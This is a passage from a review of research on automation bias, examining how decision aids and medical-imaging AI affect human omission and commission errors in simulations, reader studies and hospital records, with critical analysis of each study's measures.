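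An experiment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission more directly varied how much effort it took to check the aid. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 31 people with no experience of nuclear plants follow emergency procedures in a simulated control room. An automated system that was right about 90% of the time assessed each step, and participants had to approve or reject its assessment. In the easier version, a blue box marked the exact instrument they needed. In the harder version, the box surrounded a group of instruments, and participants had to find the right one.

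Participants rated the harder version as more mentally demanding, at 31 out of 100 compared with 24, but they rated the overall workload of both versions at about 17. Both versions were easy, and the small difference in difficulty between them had no significant effect on accuracy.

Difficulty seemed to affect how participants carried out detection tasks, in which they watched one instrument for five minutes to see whether it crossed a threshold. Watkins and colleagues report that "dependence" on the automation in these tasks rose from 41% to 52% in the harder version. This measure counts only *correct* detections that participants reported through the automated procedure, so its rise is not evidence of more omission errors. Correct detections reported by hand on the instrument panel fell from 40% to 34%. Overall accuracy went from 81% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

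The participants may have relied more on the automation when finding the instrument took more effort, but there is no sign that they missed more events. The automation was wrong in only one of the four detection tasks in each version, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people miss events when the automation is wrong.

Throughout the experiment, the participants also had to watch 12 other gauges without an aid and tap any that fell below 20%. They missed 42% of these events. These misses are not omission errors, because no aid covered the gauges, but they show how high an unaided miss rate can be when monitoring is secondary to other work. Skitka's unaided students missed only 3% of their six comparison events. If people using an aid at work missed 42% of events, the aid could be responsible for almost all of the misses or none of them, depending on which of these rates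 was closer to the unaided miss rate for that job.

Making automation more active doesn't necessarily reduce workload either. In another experiment in the same series, the automation either waited for approval before acting or acted unless the operator stopped it. Watkins and colleagues found that responses were faster when it acted by default, but workload appeared higher on some measures, perhaps because operators had to keep track of the time left to object. In the life-support task, Manzey and colleagues compared aids that only diagnosed a fault, aids that also recommended what to do, and aids that carried out the repair once the operator agreed. They found complacency and automation bias with all three.

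### Why experiments on time pressure disagree

Time pressure makes people miss more events even when they have no aid, and it may or may not also increase the number of misses that the aid causes. Suppose a person working alone misses 10% of certain events with plenty of time and 30% in a hurry. With an aid that doesn't flag those events, the same person misses 20% and 40%. Hurrying doubles the omission rate with the aid, but the aid adds ten percentage points in both cases. The sensible remedy would be more time, which the person would still need with a better aid.

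Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag, with and without an aid. The novices missed about nine percentage points more of the weapons with five seconds than with ten, and the aid did not clearly change this effect. Some of the extra misses may have come from people who saw the weapon but ran out of time to answer, because the researchers counted running out of time as answering "no weapon".

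The experiment also provides little evidence about omission errors. The aid missed only two weapons for each participant, so most of the weapons that participants missed were ones the aid had flagged.

Rosbach and colleagues found a mixed effect in a pathology experiment. They asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate displayed. Participants had ten seconds per image for half of the images and unlimited time for the rest. The researchers counted cases in which a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold but the second moved to the wrong side along with the AI's.

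Participants crossed the threshold in 19 of 280 assessments (7%) both with and without time pressure. But in these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Time pressure also slightly raised reliance on the AI across all images, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right, so when its advice was wrong, people followed it more than 7% of the time. But some of the 38 changes would have happened without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 24% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how common this was. The AI always gave an estimate, so the experiment measured commission errors, and its results may not apply to an aid that gives no alert.

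According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller showed in 2009 that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better.

Rieger and Manzey (2020) compared a highly reliable aid with a less reliable one in baggage screening, giving people either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. People searched less under time pressure and when they had an aid, and they did worse than the aid alone. Salatino and colleagues cite the study in support of the view that time pressure can lead to over-reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of people relying on an aid less when time is short.

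Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in time pressure. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments by Rice and others used much stronger pressure than theirs, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Someone with half a second to look at an image can only copy the aid or guess, while someone with five seconds can still search most of it and may search less thoroughly without relying more on the aid.

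Copying a highly reliable aid is a good way to save time, but the novices in the 2021 experiment had little reason to copy their aid because they were slightly more accurate than it was.

The experiments also use different measures of success. Rice and Keller found that overall performance improved, but a person who does as well as the aid by copying it will miss every event the aid misses. If people depend on an aid only because they are in a hurry, their total score can rise while their omission rate for those events approaches 100%. To show this, researchers would have to report results separately for the events the aid missed, and most of these experiments had too few of them.

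### Effects on the omission rate

| Change | Effect on the omission rate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steady instead of varying reliability, with several tasks | Higher (67% instead of 18% in the 1993 experiment) | Good for novices in a simulator; the reason is less certain |
| One task instead of several | Much lower when checking is easy | Good for simple gauges; automation bias still occurs in single medical tasks |
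| An aid that misses more events | Lower if people know about the misses (5% in the student experiment) | Moderate; the aid was extreme and people learned of every miss |
| An aid that raises more false alarms | Possibly lower, because people check more during silence, but they may ignore true alerts | Moderate for checking and ignored alerts; weak for omissions |
| Seeing the aid fail | Probably lower | Weak; the experiments mainly measured responses to wrong diagnoses |
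| More complex cases or interruptions | No clear change in the number of omissions the aid adds | Moderate; one experiment with medical students measured this directly |
| More effort needed to check | Probably higher | Weak; the nuclear plant experiment changed the effort only slightly |
| Less time | Higher, but perhaps no more than for people without an aid | Good that people miss more overall; weak on what the aid adds |

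## Reader studies in medical imaging

In a reader study, researchers give professionals a set of past medical images to interpret, with and without an aid, and compare their answers with the truth. This avoids some weaknesses of the flight simulations. The participants are doing their own job, and the signs they look for can be as faint as they are at work. They also see the whole image, so they have the information to catch a visible cancer that the aid misses.

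The correct answer is more certain for some images than for others. For mammograms, a biopsy or a clear result at a later screening usually establishes it. The fracture and fetal ultrasound studies discussed below relied on the agreed opinion of experts, who can also be wrong. Because cancer is rare in screening, researchers use test sets with a much higher proportion of cancer cases than a reader would normally see.

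Radiologists use "sensitivity" for the share of patients with a disease whom a reader identifies, and "specificity" for the share of healthy patients whom the reader does not flag. Unlike d′, sensitivity in this sense falls when a reader raises the response threshold.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The earliest clear evidence of omission errors in mammography came from an experiment by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The experiment was designed to estimate how often readers err when software that marks suspicious areas has missed a cancer. A British trial with 50 readers had found that the software made no overall difference, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed.

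The researchers therefore put together 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving nine with no marks and 11 with marks only in the wrong places. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the software. They recalled so few of the unmarked cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without it and find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see.

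Experienced readers who knew where to look judged that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. The table leaves those six out and gives the share of correct decisions on the rest.

| Type of case | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks | 33% | 54% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 55% | 67% |
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
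| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |

The 21-point difference on unmarked cancers is large, but it comes from only five cancers. The researchers also couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software did nine points worse even on correctly marked cancers. Chance could explain that, but if it reflects a real difference between the groups, the software accounts for only about 12 of the 21 points. The readers with the software were not obviously less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the other group.

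The original trial provides a better-controlled comparison because every reader saw every case with and without the software, in random order. In *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), the same group re-examined the trial's paper forms to see which spots readers had marked on the less obvious cancers. When the software failed to mark a cancerous area correctly, readers marked that area 4.7 percentage points less often with the software than without. When the software marked the area correctly, readers marked it 1.6 points more often. These effects roughly cancelled out, so neither was visible in the trial's average.

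A fall of 4.7 points is much smaller than 21. One likely reason is that most of the mammograms with missed cancers in the trial had marks somewhere else, so readers rarely saw an image without marks. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues also describe an American study by Taplin and others in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. These radiologists were also less likely to identify visible cancers that the software had not marked.

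Readers could be influenced by the software even when they thought poorly of it. For *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues watched readers at work and interviewed them. Readers complained that the software placed too many false marks and missed obvious features, but some still treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient. This had some basis, because in one evaluation the software placed an average of two marks per case, so a mammogram without any was unusual and more likely to be normal. However, none of these studies measured each reader's trust, so they can't show whether the readers who distrusted the software most missed fewer unmarked cancers.

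### An eye-tracking study of AI misses

The software in those studies dates from around 2000, and modern AI is much better at reading mammograms. Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested a current tool in a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), reports that ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with Lunit, a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100.

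Forty of the 60 cases were cancers, and the AI had missed 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

All ten readers probably caught fewer of these cancers in the second round. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall. With ten readers, that is the lowest value the two-sided version of the researchers' test can produce, and it occurs only if every reader changed in the same direction. The small number of readers matters more for other questions, such as whether readers in other countries or with other tools would react in the same way.

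The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second, down from 0.47. Over a 25-second reading, that is about 11 fixations instead of 12. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concluded that readers failed to detect the cancers because they made less effort to search. Pesapane draws the same conclusion in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and says the readers' visual search contracted.

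A drop of one fixation in 12 seems too small to explain why readers missed four or five more cancers out of 14. It could explain the misses if the lost fixation was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer, but the number of fixations per second doesn't measure where readers looked. The most useful measurement would be how long readers looked at each cancer they failed to recall, because it would help separate the cancers they never looked at from those they saw and dismissed.

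The explanation has a second problem. If the absence of marks made readers search less, they should also have searched less on normal mammograms without marks, because they couldn't know which unmarked areas contained cancer. Hall reports that correct AI output did not change how readers looked at the images. But the set contained only six normal cases that the AI had left unmarked, too few to determine whether readers searched less on them.

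The published accounts also disagree about a fall in the average length of a fixation from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie's article attributes it to the missed cancers, while the researchers' abstract and Hall attribute it to normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked. The abstract is the better authority. If it is right, the only evidence for reduced search on the missed cancers is the slightly lower rate of fixations.

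### Reduced search or a raised threshold

The results for healthy patients suggest that readers also became less willing to recall anyone. On the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The scores may explain why false marks, surprisingly, made readers recall fewer healthy patients. AuntMinnie's article shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. The analysis counts a mark with a score of 10 out of 100 as a false alarm, but a reader could easily take such a low score as a sign that the area was probably harmless.

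Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how much of the drop in sensitivity a general reluctance to recall could explain. The change on the wrongly marked normal cases corresponds to raising the threshold by about half a standard deviation. The same rise would reduce sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed from 71% to about 51%. It could account for around 20 of the 32 points, leaving 12 that need an explanation specific to those cancers. The estimate is rough because each median rests on 14 cases and the cancers and normal cases were not chosen to be comparable.

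The AI may not have caused all of that reluctance, because the readers always did the round without it first. They had recalled about 11 of the 14 wrongly marked normal cases in that round, and may have been stricter the second time. Remembering the cases should have helped them catch more cancers, so memory is unlikely to explain the fall. Starting half of the readers with the AI, or having another group read the cases twice without it, could have shown how much readers change between rounds anyway.

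In the British trial, readers' recall decisions for the same case differed with and without the software about 28% of the time. Many of those differences probably had nothing to do with the software.

Both rounds used the same mammograms, so the unusual mix of cases can't explain the difference between them. The mix does affect how far the result applies, because two thirds of the cases were cancers and the researchers had deliberately included many that the AI missed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, another mammography study, notes that a set with extra cancers may make readers more vigilant. The 32-point fall is good evidence that an AI's misses can mislead experienced readers, but hospital records are needed to estimate how many extra cancers they would miss in ordinary screening.

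A raised threshold fits these figures better than reduced search does, but the number of recalls alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. A reader who searches less will find fewer cancers and fewer harmless spots that look like cancer. In the 2004 experiment, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers instead of 54%, and 6% of the unmarked normal cases instead of 12%. If readers had skipped four in ten of these images and read the rest as usual, they would have recalled about 32% of the cancers and 7% of the normal cases.

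Other eye-tracking studies show that aids can lead readers to look at less of an image, but this does not always happen and is not always harmful. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes a study by Trafton Drew and colleagues in which readers concentrated on the areas the software had marked and spent less time searching for other targets. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using an AI also spent less time on the rest of the breast, but they detected cancer more accurately. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers who saw the software's boxes from the start took longer and looked at more of the lungs.

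### Fetal ultrasound

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, thirteen physicians read 750 still images, 250 of them abnormal, once with the AI and once without. They followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of the cases where it reported one that wasn't there.

Without the AI, the readers missed 46% of all abnormalities and raised false alarms in 19% of all normal cases, which gives a rough baseline. If the images that the AI got wrong were no harder than the others, the AI added about 24 percentage points to the miss rate and 57 to the false alarm rate. But those images were probably harder, so the true effects are likely smaller, and the effect on misses could be zero.

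The false-alarm figure is therefore stronger evidence of undue influence than the evidence on missed findings, the better-known risk. Physicians who raise false alarms in 19% of normal cases are very unlikely to have done so in 76% of this group without the AI. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent figures, from 23% to 30%, for how often readers rejected the AI's false positives. Some of the paper's authors work for Sonio, which makes the AI.

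Even if the AI caused extra misses, following it was a good policy for these physicians. With the AI, they missed 11.5% of abnormalities instead of 46%, raised fewer false alarms and spent 23 seconds per image instead of 40. Some of them mainly did work other than interpreting fetal ultrasound, and the AI was much better at this task than they were alone.

### Specialists who overruled the AI

Readers who are better than the AI have more reason to disagree with it. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested seven radiologists with an interest in children's imaging. The radiologists read 336 X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare condition that makes bones fragile. At least eight weeks later, they read the same X-rays again with an AI that drew boxes around suspected fractures.

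In a study by Pauling and colleagues, seven radiologists read X-rays containing 206 fractures, both alone and with an AI. The AI missed 80 of the fractures, while the average radiologist working alone missed 41. Of the 80 fractures the AI missed, 52 were ones that at least five of the seven radiologists had caught without help. The researchers report that the radiologists frequently overruled the AI when it missed a fracture. The radiologists' accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7% with the AI, even though the AI was less accurate than they were.

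The average radiologist nevertheless missed 47 fractures with the AI, six more than without it. The paper's breakdown of changed decisions shows where the extra misses came from.

| Average per radiologist | 80 fractures the AI missed | 126 fractures the AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Caught alone, missed with the AI | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| Missed alone, caught with the AI | 6.7 | 12.6 |
| Net change in fractures caught | −9.6 | +3.9 |

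When the radiologists used the AI, their omission rate on the 80 fractures it missed rose by 12 percentage points. The exact rates are uncertain, but the paper's counts of how many radiologists caught each fracture put them between 24% and 44% without the AI, and between 36% and 56% with it.

Accuracy per examination improved anyway, because the average number of false positives per radiologist fell from 59 to 36 and because a radiologist who found only one of a child's three fractures still classified the examination correctly. Many of the extra misses therefore didn't count as errors at that level. Whether those misses would matter in practice depends on whether the doctor needs to know about every fracture or only whether there is one.

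As in the Nottingham study, the radiologists always read without the AI first, and in the second round they became less ready to report findings, whether real or false. Pauling and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists may have improved between rounds and suggest including some who read twice without the AI.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that readers depend too much on AI. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various problems visible on a chest X-ray. In some conditions the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the patient's clinical history did.

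The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by less than they should have. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect". They use "automation bias" for the opposite mistake, giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it covers only how people combine two pieces of evidence, not whether they looked for the evidence properly.

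The radiologists' second mistake, which helps explain why good advice didn't help, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement. Both came largely from the same X-ray, so a low probability from the AI partly repeated what the radiologist already knew.

A radiologist can give an AI's score too little weight and still be too reassured by it, if they also treat the score as independent of their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, and the AI gives a low score that is eight times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. If the two judgements were independent, the odds should fall to 1 to 32. But suppose they overlap so much that the score should only halve the odds, to 1 to 8. A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the score half the weight that this would call for, on the logarithmic scale that Agarwal and colleagues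 use, will arrive at about 1 to 11 and be more confident that the patient is healthy than the evidence justifies.

The average results don't rule out omission errors either. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a problem was absent, but shifting their judgments towards the AI's in those cases would also have made them more likely to miss the few patients who did have the problem.

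This experiment provides better evidence that radiologists did not search less when they had the AI's predictions, because they took about 4% longer with them. However, they had to assess specific problems for every patient, so they could never skip a case because the AI gave no warning, as they might in routine screening.

Readers can also give too little weight to an AI's alerts. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the human readers who settled disagreements overruled the AI on some patients who turned out to have cancer. The AI had located the cancer correctly in around half of these cases.

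### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when the omission rates are set side by side.

| Study | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid | What readers saw when the aid missed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004), unmarked cancers | 46% | 67% | No marks |
| Taib and colleagues | 29% | 61% | No correct mark on the cancer |
| Pauling and colleagues | 24–44% | 36–56% | No box around the fracture |
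| Fetal ultrasound study | Unknown for these images | 70% | "Not Suspected" |

The omission rate rose in all three studies with a baseline, including the one in which specialists often overruled the AI. The size of the increase varied, and the visibility of the target probably explains some of the variation. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, a study of chest X-rays, the software found 93% of the distinct abnormalities but only half of the obscure ones, which readers struggle to catch even without an aid. In the fracture study, by contrast, many of the fractures the AI missed were clear to most of the radiologists. That AI had not been specifically trained on patients with fragile bones, whose X-rays can look unusual.

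A handbook chapter by the group that studied the British trial reports that the software mainly helped less sensitive readers detect easy cancers and made the most sensitive readers worse at detecting difficult ones. The less sensitive readers would have missed most of the difficult cancers anyway, so the software could not cause them to miss many more. Employers therefore can't assume that their best staff are the safest users of an imperfect aid.

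An aid's miss looks different depending on the display. When the fetal ultrasound AI missed an abnormality, the physician saw a statement that the abnormality was not suspected. Readers might defer to such a statement more than to a missing mark, although no study here compared the two. A probability gives readers more information, and they could in principle search harder when the prediction is uncertain. However, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions.

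Pesapane recommends reading the image before seeing the aid's output, which seems an obvious precaution. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes a possible example of its benefits from the 2025 eye-tracking study of mammograms. In that study, the AI's marks appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button, and the researchers suggest that radiologists began with their usual search. However, the radiologists could see the AI's overall rating of the examination from the start.

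In the 2004 experiment, readers who were told to look at the films in the normal way before consulting the software still recalled fewer of the cancers it had not marked than readers without the software did. The instruction alone is therefore not enough. Requiring readers to record a decision first would at least show which judgements they changed after seeing the marks.

Professional experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Both groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. The radiologists did not classify the same images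 without suggestions, so the results can't show exactly how much the advice harmed either group. The experiment also tested explicit advice rather than missing marks, which misled the radiologists in the Nottingham study despite their median of 14 years' experience.

Experience with a tool may even increase omission errors, because users of a good tool learn that unmarked images are usually normal. The readers in the 2004 experiment had learned this in the earlier trial, where the software missed about three in ten cancers. They then read a set of images in which it missed two in three. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

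Those readers had judged the software by its false alarms, which they could see, and did not notice that it was missing far more cancers. Hospitals could face the same problem after an update to the AI or the X-ray equipment. Hall quotes an editorial on the Nottingham study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook such a change. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients.

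## Records from deployed systems and accidents

Records from hospitals that use an AI every day are a poor source on omission errors, even though these hospitals produce far more readings than any reader study. When the AI and the radiologist both miss something, usually nobody knows there is anything to record.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, analysed 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one hospital system. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Eight sites introduced an AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

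Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They disagreed with 30% of the positive results in the first year but 12% by the second. They disagreed with 2–3% of the negative results throughout the five years after the rollout began.

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how good the alerts were, or that they began to defer to them. Either way, it concerns compliance, and the steady 2–3% is more relevant to omission errors. If radiologists had searched the cleared scans less and less, they would have found fewer of the clots that the AI missed, and this figure should have fallen. Its stability is therefore weak evidence that omission errors did not become more common over time, but it doesn't rule out an effect that was there from the start. Although the average held at 2–3%, the median radiologist's rate of disagreement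 with negative results fell steadily, while the rate among those who disagreed most fell and then partly recovered.

### Why 97% agreement is not an omission rate

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. The figures don't establish this, because most negative results are true. Radiologists reported no clot in 90% of scans before the AI was introduced, so they would have agreed with about 90% of its negative results even if it had issued them at random. Radiologists who ignored a good AI and read every scan carefully could easily agree with 97% of its negative results.

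The omission rate covers only scans in which the AI missed a clot. Suppose the AI clears 1,000 scans at each of two hospitals and misses 20 clots at each.

| Radiologist's report | Hospital A, clot | Hospital A, no clot | Hospital B, clot | Hospital B, no clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | 19 | 11 | 5 | 25 |
| No clot | 1 | 969 | 15 | 955 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 20 | 980 |

At both hospitals, the radiologists agree with the AI on 970 of the 1,000 scans, or 97%, but the omission rate is 5% at hospital A and 75% at hospital B. Both hospitals would record only the totals, with 30 scans reported as showing a clot and 970 reported as clear. The denominator of the omission rate is the number of clots that the AI missed, which is unknown because it includes clots that nobody found.

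Treating the radiologist's report as the truth doesn't help measure the omission rate. In the real data, the AI and the radiologist both reported a clot in 8.92% of scans, and the radiologist alone reported one in another 1.57%. If every report was right, the AI caught 85% of the clots and the radiologists caught the rest, so the omission rate was zero. This method would give zero however carelessly the radiologists read, because it counts patients as healthy when both the AI and the radiologist missed their clots.

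The 97% figure also weights every radiologist equally, including those who read only a few scans. Across all the scans that the AI cleared, radiologists agreed with the negative result 98.2% of the time. They diagnosed a clot in the rest, roughly 850 of about 48,000 scans. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, but they show that radiologists did not always rely on the AI's negative results.

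The timing of the alerts may have encouraged radiologists to search the scans themselves. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. The absence of an alert when they began could mean either that the AI had found nothing or that it had not finished, so they had good reason to start reading as usual.

### What follow-up scans and deaths can add

A repeat scan may reveal a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Of 35,896 patients scanned with the AI in use, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. Where both had reported no clot the first time, both again reported none in 87% of the repeat scans. In the other 13%, roughly 140 patients, at least one reported a clot.

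Some of those patients may have had a clot all along, while others developed one later or received a false alarm. The 13% can't be applied to the patients who never returned, since those who had a second scan presumably still had worrying symptoms. The AI also assessed the repeat scans, so it could have missed the same clot twice.

Repeat scans can also make a radiologist look wrong for overruling the AI. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, the radiologist and the AI both reported no clot in 54% of repeat scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the diagnoses were uncertain. But doctors treat diagnosed clots with blood thinners, and a clot may be gone by the next scan. Even when both had reported a clot the first time, both reported one again in only 36% of repeat scans. Judging from the percentages, only about 48 patients had a repeat scan after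 a diagnosis by the radiologist alone.

The study's abstract reports no change in mortality, but its table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% of patients before the AI to 5.13% after, a difference about five times its standard error. Deaths within a year hardly changed. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%, so the rise is not good evidence that the AI did harm. Those changes would also make steady mortality weak evidence that the AI was safe.

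Mortality is an insensitive measure of missed clots. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates of over 30% for untreated clots and under 10% for treated ones, so missing a clot might add 20 percentage points to a patient's risk of dying. About one scan in ten shows a clot. If the AI caused radiologists to miss an extra 5% of clots, about one patient in 200 would be affected, and overall mortality would rise by 0.1 percentage points. The 30-day comparison has a standard error of 0.15 points, which is too large to detect an effect of that size.

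Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effect by using the staggered rollout to compare sites that had it with sites still waiting. This would account for the pandemic better than a before-and-after comparison. It would still measure the net effect, in which extra clots found because of alerts can cancel out extra clots missed because the AI gave no alert.

### How to find events that both missed

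One way to find shared misses is independent double reading, in which another radiologist reads every scan without seeing the AI's result or the first report. The overlap between the two readings also gives an estimate of how many clots both radiologists missed. Suppose one radiologist finds 80 clots and another finds 70, with 56 found by both. The second found 70% of the first one's clots, so presumably found 70% of all clots, which puts the total at 100. Together they found 94, so both missed about six. The true number of shared misses is probably higher, because a clot that is faint to one radiologist tends to be faint to the other.

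In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) used three AIs to check 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital for bleeding in the skull. Two radiologists had already reported on each scan. Of 176 confirmed bleeds, the on-call radiologist had missed 24, and the second radiologist had caught 16 of those. At least one AI found each of the eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed.

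The second radiologist caught every bleed that the on-call radiologist had caught. This suggests that the second radiologist had read the first report, in which case the readings were not independent. Nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three AIs had cleared, so any scan with a bleed that all five missed is still counted as healthy.

The hospital was not using any of the AIs at the time, so the radiologists' misses can serve as an unaided baseline. The most accurate AI missed 17 bleeds. The on-call radiologists had missed seven of these (41%), compared with 17 of the 159 bleeds that the AI found (11%). The sample is small, but it suggests that radiologists who use this AI and miss 40% of the bleeds it misses might be doing no worse than they would alone.

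Experts can also review cases later to find events that were missed. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists checked the work of an AI used by a British company that reads scans remotely. They found 16 bleeds that it had missed, 14% of the total, and described none as significant. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* compares an AI's results and the hospital's final reports with experts' readings. The AI missed 11 bleeds, all of which were in the reports. If the radiologists had the AI's result when they wrote their reports, their omission rate would be zero. But even with a true rate of 20%, they would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

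Expert review takes a lot of work because shared misses are rare among cleared scans. At hospital A in the example, reviewers might have to re-read all 970 scans to find the one clot that both the aid and the original reader missed.

Screening programmes can find the cases they missed by tracking which of the people they cleared turn out to be ill. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

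There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms.

The trial is much stronger evidence about patients' welfare than agreement rates, because it had a randomized control group and did not depend on the original readers to find their own mistakes. But it doesn't provide an omission rate, because it too measures only the net effect and some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening. To find the omission errors, researchers would have to review the original mammograms of women whose interval cancers the AI had not marked, and judge whether readers without the AI would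 have recalled those women.

### Second readers and an AI's first opinion

In double reading, the second reader may catch fewer of the cancers the first reader missed if they see the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with mammograms from 220 women. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw boxes drawn by either an AI or one of five other radiologists. They could accept or dismiss the boxes or add their own. In half the cases, they knew whether the boxes came from the AI. Biopsies and two years of follow-up established which breasts had cancer, so the researchers could count the cancers that both readers missed.

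| First reader's opinion | Number of readings | Second reader was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 943 (94%) |

The second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. These counts combine cases with AI and human first readers. Some of the 32 were probably just hard to see, and the study had no comparison group that read the same mammograms without a first opinion.

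When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that second readers would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. This was mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms, so it doesn't mean that they searched harder where the AI had drawn no box.

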